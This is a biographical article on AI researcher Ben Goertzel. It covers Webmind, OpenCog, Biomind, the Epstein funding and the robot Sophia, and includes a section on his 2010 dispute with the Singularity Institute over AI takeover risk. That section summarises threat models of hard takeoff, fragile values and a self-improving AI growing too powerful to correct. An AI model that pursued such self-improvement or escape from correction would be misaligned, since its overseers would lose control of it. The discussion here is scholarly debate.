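# Ben Goertzel's career, from mathematics PhD to head of SingularityNET

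## Mathematics, university posts and Webmind, 1985 to 2001

Ben Goertzel (born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966 to American parents) is a mathematician and AI researcher who has tried since the 1990s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, roughly as people can. He heads SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services with its own blockchain token, a tradable digital unit recorded on a ledger that many computers keep and nobody owns. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to reason over them. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, and large language models are the best-known kind.

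### Education and university posts

Goertzel told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he first learned about the idea of smart machines from science fiction such as *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's novels, and then, around 1973 or 1974, found a second-hand copy of *The Prometheus Project*. In that 1968 book, the physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people within a few decades and asked what humanity should use them for. Around 1980 Goertzel read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which describes the mind as a collection of patterns, and began writing AI programs on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory, but they did not work. The academic AI of the time, mostly programs that applied an expert's if-then rules, bored him, so he studied mathematics, which he thought would be useful whatever he did later.

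At fifteen, Goertzel entered Simon's Rock College in Massachusetts, which takes students of high-school age. In a CV from about 1999, he lists a BA in mathematics there (1982–85), a year at New York University's Courant Institute (1985–86) and doctoral study at Temple University in Philadelphia (1987–89). Avi Lin supervised his thesis, "A Multilevel Approach to Global Optimization". Goertzel's 2021 CV dates the doctorate to 1989, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, dates it to 1990.

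Global optimization is the search for the point where a function takes its lowest value anywhere in a space of possibilities. A method that only steps downhill stops at the bottom of the first valley it enters, which may be well above the lowest one. A global method needs a way to search beyond that valley without checking every point. Goertzel followed his thesis with a journal paper, "Global Optimization by Multilevel Search" (1992), and with papers on two standard techniques for the same problem, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Simulated annealing accepts some uphill steps at random to escape from valleys. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Goertzel later used this kind of evolutionary search in his AI designs.

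Goertzel held academic posts in three countries between 1989 and 1998. He was an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (1989–93), a lecturer in computer science at the University of Waikato in New Zealand (1994), a research fellow in psychology at the University of Western Australia in Perth (1995–97) and an assistant professor of computer science at the College of Staten Island in New York (1997–98). These titles come from his 1999 CV. His 2021 CV lists the Waikato post as a senior lectureship and the Staten Island post as an associate professorship. The 1999 CV is probably more reliable, since he wrote it closer to the events.

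### The psynet model

During these years Goertzel published four academic books on a single theory of mind: *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), *The Evolving Mind* (1993), *Chaotic Logic* (1994) and *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997). His 2021 CV dates *Chaotic Logic* to 1997, which looks like a mistake, because his 1999 CV and one he wrote around 2002 both give 1994. He also wrote a biography of the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling (1995) with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel.

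He called the theory the psynet model, "psy" for mind and "net" for network. Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, traced it largely to the philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who held that ideas spread and affect related ideas. In Goertzel's version, a mind is a population of "actors", small processes that can transform, create and destroy one another. Many of them work by recognizing patterns in the world or in other actors. Each passes attention to related actors. In some groups, the actors keep regenerating one another, and Goertzel identified thoughts and feelings with these self-sustaining groups. The groups settle into what he called a dual network, which links each topic sideways to similar topics and vertically to more general and more specific ones.

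Much of the argument depends on forgetting. A finite mind that creates an actor for every pattern it notices soon runs out of room, so it has to discard the weakest. Goertzel treated this cycle of creation and disposal as evolution by natural selection. Because of the discarding, general beliefs outlive the evidence for them. Suppose a mind knows that birds fly and that flying things can fall, but has kept no memory of any bird falling. It has to infer that birds can fall, whereas a mind with complete memories could look up a case. Goertzel held that minds need reasoning at all only because their memories are incomplete in this way.

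In the model, limited resources also explain short-term memory, where the mind tries out many groupings of a few items. Short-term memory has to stay small because N items have 2^N subsets, which is 128 for seven items and more than a billion for thirty. The last part of the model is the self, a pattern that a mind recognizes in its own past, more easily when it is in the company of similar minds.

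By Goertzel's own account, this theory settled little about how to build a machine. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalled that he had tried for years to turn the model into a rigorous mathematical theory and failed. It ruled out some designs and suggested a general direction, but it did not specify which actors a mind needs or how they should divide the work. His working definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, also left the means largely open, so most of the substance had to come from engineering.

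### Intelligenesis and the Webmind engine

Goertzel wrote a first prototype in the programming language Haskell in 1994. By his account, it did little except use up the computer's memory. He made a new plan because of the internet, since a network of computers seemed like the natural hardware for a mind if a mind is a network of semi-independent agents. He told Shapira that he became convinced an AI's nodes should run on machines all over the world, with no central owner. He expected such a program to seed a "global brain", an intelligence emerging from the internet as a whole. SingularityNET is a later form of the idea of running AI on a network with no central owner.

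Late in 1996 Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, came across Goertzel's writing online, and early in 1997 he moved back from Perth to start a company, Intelligenesis, with her. John Rogers, a trade journalist who covered the company before its product launch, names the two as its founders. Goertzel counts six co-founders by the time Pazer's family provided seed money in early 1998. The company later renamed itself Webmind after its software.

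The Webmind engine implemented the psynet's actors as pieces of Java code. Nodes were the basic units, and links recorded relations between them, such as similarity or logical implication. "Stimulus" actors carried attention around the network, and "wanderer" actors moved from node to node building new links. The final design had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. Modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals sat on top of this layer. The modules were meant to use one another's results. Processes resembling a neural network would find loose associations to guide the reasoning, an evolutionary process would generate new concepts, and the reasoning module would then evaluate them.

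Much of the reasoning came from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who brought his own half-built AI, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang defined intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has to take on new tasks at any moment, meet deadlines and make guesses that it may later have to retract. As the team absorbed these ideas, it moved away from using the brain as a model. By 1999 the code's complexity was causing problems, and Goertzel assigned a complete rewrite to a group in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, led by Cassio Pennachin. Pennachin had joined in 1998 as a 21-year-old student after offering to work for a month unpaid.

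Language was the worst technical problem. Karin Verspoor, who ran the language work, told a Princeton newspaper that hand-coding every relation between concepts leads to a dead end, and that the team was trying to give the program the tools to learn for itself. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000) described the project as a kind of child-rearing. But in Goertzel's account from the following year, learning language from texts alone had gone badly, and the engineers had resorted to linguists' databases of explicit rules, which he regarded as a partial solution.

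His longer-term answer was "Baby Webmind", a version that would act in a simple world of files, directories and data series and talk with people about what it did there. It would understand "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file between directories. In April 2001 he conceded that this part did not yet work.

Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together across many machines. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, and the slow experiments also made its hundreds of interacting parameters harder to tune. A Brazilian engineer then rewrote the core thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C. The whole system had more than 750,000 lines of Java, though much of that was infrastructure the program still needed. Goertzel described the machine as three-quarters finished. That is hard to credit as a measurement,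 because the team never got to test whether general intelligence would emerge once all the parts interacted and learned, which was the question the project existed to answer.

### Products and money

The company sold simpler software to pay for the research. Pazer had the idea for the first product. On Wall Street, the analysts who crunched numbers and those who read the news sat in separate rooms, and he thought a program might combine their work. The Webmind Market Predictor forecast currency and index futures from price data and the text of the daily news. Rogers reported the company's own test, in which news data raised the profitability of five trading models by 300% to more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades from an average of 57% to about 84%.

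Those numbers may be unreliable, because they came from the seller and because the enhanced models made far fewer trades, which leaves more room for luck. Rogers's report doesn't indicate whether the test used data that the developers had held back while tuning. Goertzel found it nearly impossible to convince anyone that a prediction system worked, because the field had so many frauds and so many clever people who had fooled themselves. A small fund based on the software eventually started. Goertzel and Pazer also patented the method. His 2021 CV dates the grant to 2001, but his CV from about 2002 lists the application as still pending.

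The other products were a text classifier, a search engine and a recommendation system for shopping sites. Goertzel claimed 98% accuracy for the classifier, compared with 40% to 60% for rival products, but did not describe the test. According to Sherwood, the company signed its first commercial partner, the internet-monitoring firm NetCurrents, on June 7, 2000, more than three years after Goertzel and Pazer had begun. None of the products ran on the full AI engine, which was too slow and needed too many machines. The Market Predictor and the classifier reused fragments of its code. The search engine used a kind of weighted thesaurus, made of relations between words that the AI engine had computed in advance.

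The firm raised roughly $21 million from private investors, according to Goertzel's 2002 CV, which says he raised some of it himself and played a supporting role in raising some. The first wave of money came from readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column, and a small Chicago venture firm invested in early 1999. Goertzel recalled that one of its partners pitched the company as a cocktail-party investment, which would either make people rich or leave them with a story about an interesting swindle. Andy Siciliano, a former currency trader, became chief executive in April 1999, as Intelligenesis (1999) announced, and brought in capital of his own and from associates.

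Goertzel says the whole company had 130 staff at one point, 60 of them in Brazil. He says he managed "80+" people and that the AI team had 50 at its peak.

### The Extropians, SL4 and Yudkowsky's visit

Goertzel met some of Webmind's staff, and many of the people he discussed ideas with, through email lists. One list belonged to the Extropians, who were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. It was a center for transhumanist discussion in the late 1990s. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as wanting to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Their libertarian politics annoyed him (he considered himself something of an anarcho-socialist), but he had found nowhere else to argue about AGI with so many people who took it seriously. He hired one of the libertarians,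 Sasha Chislenko, at Webmind.

Goertzel remembers that most members of the list expected humans, with some upgrades, to remain in charge, while perhaps a tenth thought that human intelligence was nowhere near the physical limit and that machines would far surpass it. He belonged to the minority, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. John Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, also recalls both men being on the list in the late 1990s. A smaller list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), grew out of this minority. It was meant for people whom no future could shock, including one where humans compare to superintelligence roughly as amoebas do to humans.

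In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind's New York office. In his October 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel says Yudkowsky came to persuade the team "to maybe stop", or failing that to think hard about safety and about making AGI good for everyone. Goertzel was blunter when speaking to Shapira, describing the visit as a talk about how the company should stop what it was doing. Both accounts are Goertzel's and date from about 25 years after the visit.

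Goertzel adds that Yudkowsky worried less about extinction at that time, because Yudkowsky believed that he alone knew how to build an ethical superintelligence. If Goertzel remembers this correctly, Yudkowsky's objection in 2000 was mainly to Webmind building AGI, and much less to anyone building it at all.

Yudkowsky did have something to object to in the company's ambitions. In the April 2001 overview, Goertzel predicted a first complete Webmind within 9 to 24 months of new funding. He thought the program could start rewriting its own source code a couple of years after that, and that each improvement would make it better at improving itself. From that point, he expected it to take years, probably not hours, to reach superhuman intelligence, which he presented as the goal of the work.

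### The collapse

By then the company had closed, on April 2, 2001. The fullest account is an essay Goertzel dated one week later, and it gives a founder's view. As internet stocks fell through 2000, the dot-com firms that might have bought Webmind's software began laying off staff, and larger companies put off their purchases. An overseas media company that had agreed to invest negotiated for eight months and then withdrew. Siciliano's circle lined up replacement money, but much of it fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Several rounds of layoffs followed. Staff in the Brazilian office, who knew little of the trouble, learned by email that it was everyone's last day. Webmind Inc. announced that it would very probably file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for liquidating a company, and said its AI engine had been due in mid-2002.

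Goertzel thought that the last investment would have kept the firm alive but would not have secured its future. He also blamed weak marketing and the lack of any product that was easy to sell. For a long time the company sold licenses and then gave away weeks of its engineers' time helping customers use them, before realizing it could charge for this help. His own account suggests that a deeper problem was paying dozens of salaries a month for open-ended research with money that seldom lasted more than a few months. He partly acknowledges this when he wishes the company had had five years of funding at the outset.

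A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the engine without pay, which led to its successor, Novamente. In June 2001 Goertzel sent the Extropians list *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), a business plan for a new company, with about a dozen former Webmind employees, that would apply the AI to genetic data. That September he took a one-year research fellowship in computer science at the University of New Mexico. A $100,000 grant from financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation paid his salary.

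## Novamente, Biomind, the Singularity Institute and OpenCog, 2001 to 2010

### Novamente's contracts and virtual pets

Goertzel's fellowship at the University of New Mexico ran out in 2002. In his résumé from that time, he said he was looking for a full-time research post while consulting for several young companies he had helped start. One of these was Novamente, where former Webmind staff were building a new AI engine. Novamente lacked the investor funding that Webmind had spent on open-ended research, so it paid its programmers by writing software for clients.

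Goertzel ran the company until 2011, and Cassio Pennachin again led much of the engineering. In his 2021 CV, Goertzel counts more than twenty consulting contracts and a team of fifteen programmers and scientists, plus two salespeople. The team wrote search tools for US Army intelligence, language software for a language-learning website, and game-playing agents for an Air Force study of how people from different cultures behave. StockMood, a site that rated the mood of financial news, won an award at a technology conference in 2008. Goertzel also spent a year (2005–06) working at a Virginia Tech laboratory, where he assessed language software for the National Security Agency.

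This work kept the team together, but most customers wanted a narrow tool. Goertzel describes only one of the grants and contracts he lists for 2002 to 2009, from the company Enhanced Education, as funding for AGI research itself.

Novamente's virtual pets were closer to its research. They were dogs for online virtual worlds, and players could teach them tricks. To teach a dog to fetch, the player acted out the behavior, sometimes with a second player taking the dog's part. The software then searched for a short program that would reproduce what it had observed, the dog tried it out, and the player rewarded or corrected the result. Goertzel saw this as a cheap version of the "Baby Webmind" plan, with a simulated body and many human teachers. His CV lists a launch in an online children's game for April 2010, but the 2021 version still describes that launch as upcoming, so it is poor evidence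 that the game came out.

### Biomind and chronic fatigue syndrome

Biomind, the genetics company he had proposed to the Extropians in 2001, was smaller. Goertzel reports that it had seven programmers and biologists, raised a little over $400,000 from private investors, and sold its gene-analysis software to the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

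Biomind's best-known published result came from CDC data on chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness with no laboratory test. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues at Biomind and the CDC tested whether small genetic differences could separate patients from healthy people, and published the results in the journal *Pharmacogenomics* in 2006. They had data on 28 single-letter DNA variations in 43 patients and 58 controls. Their program searched combinations of these variations for rules of the form "a person with this variant and that variant has the syndrome". The best rules were right about 76% of the time, correctly identifying 28 of the 43 patients and 49 of the 58 controls.

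Calling everyone healthy would have been right 57% of the time, so the rules carried some information about this group. But a search through many combinations in only 101 people will find some rules that fit by chance.

No independent team appears to have replicated the rules in new patients. In 2009 Huang, Hsu and Lin trained other classifiers, but they used data from the same CDC project, so their work was not an independent check. In 2025 the DecodeME study compared the DNA of more than 15,000 patients with that of about 260,000 other people and found eight regions linked to the illness. None of them contains any of the three genes that mattered most in the 2006 rules (TPH2, COMT and NR3C1), although DecodeME tested variants one at a time and could have missed an effect that needs a combination of variants.

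Goertzel makes much stronger claims in his CV. He credits Biomind with discovering "the genetic basis" of chronic fatigue syndrome and "the genetic cause" of Parkinson's disease, which he says lies in mutations of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The 2006 paper describes a classifier that did better than chance on one small sample, which does not establish a cause.

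### How OpenCog was meant to work

In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released part of Novamente's code as OpenCog, an open-source project that anyone could join. The fullest statement of the design is *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), two volumes by Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, a programmer who worked on the system's learning methods. Like the psynet model, the design treats a mind as many processes working on one network, but it also specifies what those processes are.

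The Atomspace, OpenCog's shared memory, is a network. Its nodes stand for things such as "ball" or "toy", and its links stand for relations between them, such as "a ball is a toy". Each statement has a truth value made of two numbers. Strength is roughly how often the statement holds, and confidence reflects how much evidence there is for it. A dog that has seen two balls bounce and one that has seen two thousand might both give "balls bounce" a strength of 1, but the second dog's confidence would be much higher.

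Items also have attention values, which include short-term importance and long-term importance. Short-term importance determines how much processing an item gets now, and long-term importance determines whether it stays in memory. OpenCog treats importance as a kind of money. The system pays an item when it helps to achieve a goal, charges it rent while it occupies the system's attention, and passes some of its importance to related items. The system eventually deletes items with too little long-term importance, which implements the forgetting in Goertzel's earlier theory.

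Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the reasoning method, used to draw uncertain conclusions from uncertain statements. It grew partly out of Pei Wang's reasoning system at Webmind, which also chained together statements about categories. Wang had rejected probability theory as a basis because a mind with too little knowledge cannot keep a consistent set of probabilities, but Goertzel wanted to keep probability theory. He first called his version Probabilistic Term Logic and published the full account in a 2008 book with the mathematician Matthew Iklé, Izabela Freire Goertzel and Ari Heljakka.

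Deduction in PLN works as follows. Suppose that in some town 80% of choir members play an instrument, and 90% of people who play an instrument can read music. Overall, 30% of the town plays an instrument and 40% can read music. What share of the choir can read music? Let A be choir members, B people who play and C people who read music, and let s be the strength of a statement. The formula is:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))(s(C) − s(B)s(BC))/(1 − s(B))

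The first term, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, covers choir members who play. The second covers the fifth of the choir who don't. Of every 100 townspeople, 30 play and 27 of those read music, which leaves 13 readers among the 70 who don't play, or about 19%. Applying that rate to the fifth of the choir adds about 0.04. The total is about 0.76, so by PLN's formula roughly 76% of the choir can read music.

This depends on an independence assumption. Among people who play an instrument, choir members must be no more likely than anyone else to read music, and the same must hold among people who don't play. The assumption is doubtful for people who don't play, since the singers among them may well have learned to read music in the choir. If all of them had, the right answer would be 92%. When the system also has direct evidence about choir members, PLN can merge the two estimates, giving more weight to the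 one with higher confidence. Without such evidence the error remains, and a long chain of deductions can accumulate many such errors.

To learn how to do things, OpenCog uses MOSES, an evolutionary program learning method that Moshe Looks developed in his doctoral work. MOSES starts from a simple program, generates variants, scores them on the task, identifies which changes tend to work well together, and builds new candidates from those changes. It also rewrites each program in a standard simplified form, so it does not waste time on two programs that look different but do the same thing.

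Each method gets stuck in its own way. PLN can draw far more conclusions than any computer has time for. MOSES may need to test thousands of programs, but a person teaching a dog to fetch will not sit through thousands of attempts. Goertzel's central hope was that each process could get the others unstuck, which he called cognitive synergy. Attention values would guide PLN to the inferences worth making, PLN could use memories of earlier games to reject programs that were likely to fail, and MOSES could find patterns for PLN to reason about.

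The idea is plausible but hard to test, and in 2010 the synergy was still only hoped for. In *Engineering General Intelligence*, Goertzel and his co-authors argued that much of it might appear only once most of the parts were working together, so a half-built system could look unimpressive even if the design was right. If so, poor early results would be weak evidence against OpenCog, but its builders would also have had little evidence that it would work.

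Goertzel was optimistic about the schedule. In the 2000s he gave a talk titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", by which he meant a well-funded, concentrated effort. His 2014 essay collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, still had a ten-year estimate in its title.

### The name "artificial general intelligence"

While building Novamente, Goertzel and Pennachin were also editing a book of designs for machines with general intelligence. Goertzel's résumé from about 2002 gives its working title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase "Real AI" would have annoyed other AI researchers. Goertzel says Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested replacing it with "artificial general intelligence". The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005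 according to Goertzel and in 2007 according to its publisher, Springer.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before Goertzel and Legg did, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a person. The paper had little influence on AI researchers, and Goertzel and Legg seem to have arrived at the phrase independently. Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, also took part in the discussions about the name.

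Goertzel established the term, and the conferences probably mattered as much as the book. He chaired a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel co-chaired its program committee, and Wang helped edit the proceedings. The meetings became annual and gave people with different designs a place to publish work on general intelligence, at a time when many AI researchers regarded the goal as disreputable.

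### Director of Research at the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote one of the book's chapters. In 2000, the year he visited Webmind, he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers wanted to work out how to make "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably good for people, before anyone built a powerful AI.

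Even so, the institute helped to launch OpenCog. It and Novamente provided the project's first funding in 2008, and Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at SIAI while the support lasted. He wrote in October 2010 that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there (Goertzel, 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*). The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's head, and SIAI decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel later gave up the title, before October 2010, but stayed on as an adviser.

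He wrote the post because readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments under an earlier post about OpenCog. Several hoped that his project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that continuing without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progressing toward advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He complained that he could find no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from conversations and scattered writings. He stated its four premises in his own words, not the institute's.

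According to the first, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other beings. He could have objected more strongly, since engineers do not pick minds at random.

The second premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with almost the right values could soon end up with terrible ones. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that leaving out a single value, such as our dislike of boredom, might produce a future that repeats one pleasant experience forever. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. This reply is weak because all of those changes took place in creatures with the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from them about what happens when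 someone copies the values imperfectly into a different kind of mind.

The next premise was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that people have no chance of stopping it. Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but thought it very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. The last premise was that a hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design would probably be fatal. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds, which he thought would depend on features of the AI that only experiments with early systems could reveal.

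Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and he did not argue that the risk was small. He complained that the institute had shown a disaster to be possible and then treated it as likely. He was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which may be wrong. Nobody knew how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. And he suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

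Goertzel instead wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot helpers, study their ethics and abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He thought delaying AGI would also harm people, since AGI could help cure diseases, and suggested the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

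Readers on the institute's side replied that the disagreement was narrower than he made it sound. They argued that if Goertzel believed OpenCog would settle on good goals before it became too powerful to correct, he was working on Friendly AI himself, and the dispute was about how precisely a designer has to understand those goals. Others pointed out that companies already pursue profit, and governments economic growth, at the expense of what people want. They argued that if people cannot restrain organizations no smarter than themselves, they have little reason to expect success with something smarter.

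The first of these replies matters most, because Goertzel's plan depends almost entirely on his expectation of gradual progress. Early AGIs would have to stay weak long enough for people to learn from them. He acknowledged that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea would consider even toddler-level AGIs too dangerous to build.

He also claimed that most knowledgeable outsiders rejected the idea, and named the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom turned out to be an awkward example, because five years later, in *Superintelligence* (2015), Goertzel responded to a book in which Bostrom argued that advanced AI might be a major threat to humanity's existence and that governments should heavily regulate its development.

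Goertzel's relations with the Singularity Institute stayed friendly. In January 2012 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

### Jeffrey Epstein's money

Jeffrey Epstein, whose foundation had paid for the New Mexico fellowship, continued to provide money occasionally until 2016. In his 2026 statement *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel wrote that mutual friends had introduced them in 2001, when he was struggling to pay the rent, and that Epstein asked better questions about AGI than most potential funders. In an interview for The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), he said he began asking Epstein for more money around 2008, during a divorce and the financial crisis.

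Epstein pleaded guilty that same year in Florida to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Emails released by the US Justice Department show that Goertzel knew Epstein was going to jail. Cockerell's (2026) investigation for Coda Story, *All my fundees have blue eyes*, quotes a May 2008 message in which Goertzel was eager to work with Epstein toward a "human-obsoleting thinking machine". When Epstein told him about the jail term, Goertzel answered that, as he understood it, the girls had been old enough to know what they were doing and society had no moral right to lock Epstein up. He blamed the architecture of the human brain, which he hoped his AGI work would supersede. The Beachcomber reported that Goertzel wrote to congratulate Epstein after his release in 2009.

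Goertzel told Coda Story that his remark about the girls was "regrettable and unfortunate in hindsight" and that he had believed Epstein was involved with adult women. Cockerell also reported that Goertzel asked Epstein in 2013 to fund a "toddler robot". Goertzel said their discussions were about measuring the robots' IQ and were never sexual.

Goertzel estimates the total at about $360,000, but his accounts of the timing conflict. In his 2026 statement Goertzel says that about $100,000 of it came after the 2008 sentencing and the rest before. His own year-by-year list shows nearly the reverse:

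| Year | Amount | Main purposes he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $100,000 | Fellowship in New Mexico |
| 2009 | about $62,000 | Six months' work on *Engineering General Intelligence* (about $50,000, from memory), a conference, a videographer |
| 2011 | $10,000 | AGI work, through the transhumanist group Humanity+ |
| 2013 | $50,000 | Humanity+; matching money for a Hong Kong grant |
| 2014 | $70,000 | Matching money for a Hong Kong grant; an AI laboratory in Ethiopia |
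| 2015 | $65,000 | Matching money for a Hong Kong grant; longevity research |
| 2016 | $3,000 | Conference refreshments |

On these figures, about $260,000 came after the sentencing. Goertzel told The Beachcomber that the Hong Kong government would add nine times as much to a private matching contribution of about $25,000.

Federal prosecutors charged Epstein with sex trafficking in July 2019. That month, the New York Times article *Jeffrey Epstein Hoped to Seed Human Race With His DNA* (Stewart, Goldstein and Silver-Greenberg, 2019) described Epstein's interest in scientists and transhumanism. It quoted an email in which Goertzel wrote, "I have no desire to talk about Epstein right now." He added that the newspaper reports went "way beyond what I thought his misdoings and kinks were".

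In 2026 Goertzel said that he had met Epstein only in offices and at his home office, never visited his island or flew on his plane, and knew nothing of his crimes against girls. He also told The Beachcomber that in 2008 a person would have had to search local newspapers to learn about the plea deal. The newspaper found that The New York Times, CBS News and The Guardian had covered the case that year. One Times article described a police account involving a 14-year-old girl. Goertzel said he did not remember reading any of the coverage, and in his written statement he took "full ownership" of his failure to look into it.

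## Hong Kong, Hanson Robotics and the launch of SingularityNET, 2011 to 2023

### Grants and a hedge fund

Some of Epstein's later donations served as matching money for government grants in Hong Kong, where Goertzel did much of his work in the 2010s. He began a project with Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2010, and in 2011 he took an apartment there with Ruiting Lian, whom he married the next year. He lived partly in Maryland until 2013, according to the chronology that Goertzel (2011) published with his biography and later extended. In the AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*, he told Lex Fridman that he moved mostly because he had fallen in love.

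Yu led three of the government grants, and Goertzel's companies sponsored them. The first paid seven programmers to build video-game characters controlled by OpenCog (2010–12). The second paid six to work on toy robots that could learn and form bonds with their owners (2013–14), and the third paid seven to build software characters that would help people choose what to watch or read (2014–16). All three had practical aims, but by Goertzel's account they paid for work on OpenCog itself.

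He also co-founded Aidyia, which used AI to predict share prices, and was its chief scientist from 2011 to 2015. The company revived the idea behind Webmind's Market Predictor with more kinds of data. Wan reported in *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund* that the program would base its forecasts on prices and trading volumes, news and social media in several languages, and economic and accounting figures. Aidyia first worked on Hong Kong shares. The government lent it about $600,000 over two years, to be repaid only if the research led directly to profits above a set level. Aidyia then turned to American shares, and Goertzel told Wan that the fund would start small and begin trading with real money in June.

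How Aidyia ended is unclear. Preqin's *Aidyia*, a profile in a database of investment firms, describes the firm in the past tense but gives no closing date or reason. The fund's returns don't seem to be public either, so outsiders can't tell whether its predictions were any good.

### Hanson Robotics

At a futurist conference around 2007, Goertzel met David Hanson, a sculptor who had turned to building lifelike robots. Both men loved the science fiction of Philip K. Dick and wanted to create a benevolent AGI. Goertzel was looking for an algorithm that could absorb human values, while Hanson wanted to build a machine that could look people in the eye, so that they would come to love it and it would love them back. Goertzel invited Hanson to speak in Hong Kong and introduced him to investors there, whose money allowed him to move his company, Hanson Robotics, to the city.

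Goertzel's biography from mid-2011 lists him as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, but his 2021 CV dates that job to 2014–2019, followed by a year as chief science adviser. In the Fridman interview, Goertzel said he was not closely involved when Hanson first arrived, because he was busy with AGI research and the trading project, and that he later spent a few years as chief scientist and head of software. The 2011 title therefore probably reflected a loose affiliation, and the CV gives the years when he did the job.

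He hoped that robots working as nurses, teachers and household helpers would learn compassion from the people around them, much as children do. Unlike the artificial toddlers he had proposed in 2010, these machines would also be commercial products. In practice, he told Fridman, "the robot is always broken." Glare interfered with the cameras, and the speech recognition of the time could not reliably recognize Hong Kong accents, so the robots often misheard people and replied to things they had not said.

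### What ran Sophia

Hanson's team first switched on Sophia, a robot with a woman's face and a transparent skull, in February 2016 and showed it in public at a Texas festival the following month. Goertzel explained in 2018 that three different systems had controlled it:

- A "timeline editor" played back a script. The team used it for speeches and for some interviews with questions agreed in advance.
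- A chatbot chose from a large stock of prepared replies, and sometimes took an answer from the internet or generated one partly at random.
- OpenCog added some learning and reasoning, but was still mostly a research system.

*Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) gives the fullest description of the chatbot. Riccio, a theater professor, wrote characters for Hanson's robots and was the company's creative director until early 2019. A microphone recorded the speaker, and Google's servers turned the recording into unpunctuated lowercase text. The dialogue software searched this text for keywords and picked the most suitable reply. More than 30 small motors moved the robot's face as it spoke, and many of them were attached to the inside of the face. If processing took too long, the robot ran through preset expressions that made it look thoughtful. The writers also gave Sophia a backstory as a young creature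 that was "still learning", so audiences would forgive its mistakes.

Most of what the public saw came from the script or the chatbot. Riccio reports that 90% of Sophia's events were scripted at first, and that the robot could later switch between script and chatbot or hold a whole conversation in chatbot mode. According to Quartz, people wrote the robot's jokes on *The Tonight Show* and its remarks at the United Nations. Snow (2018) found that much of its speech at the CES technology show was also coded in advance.

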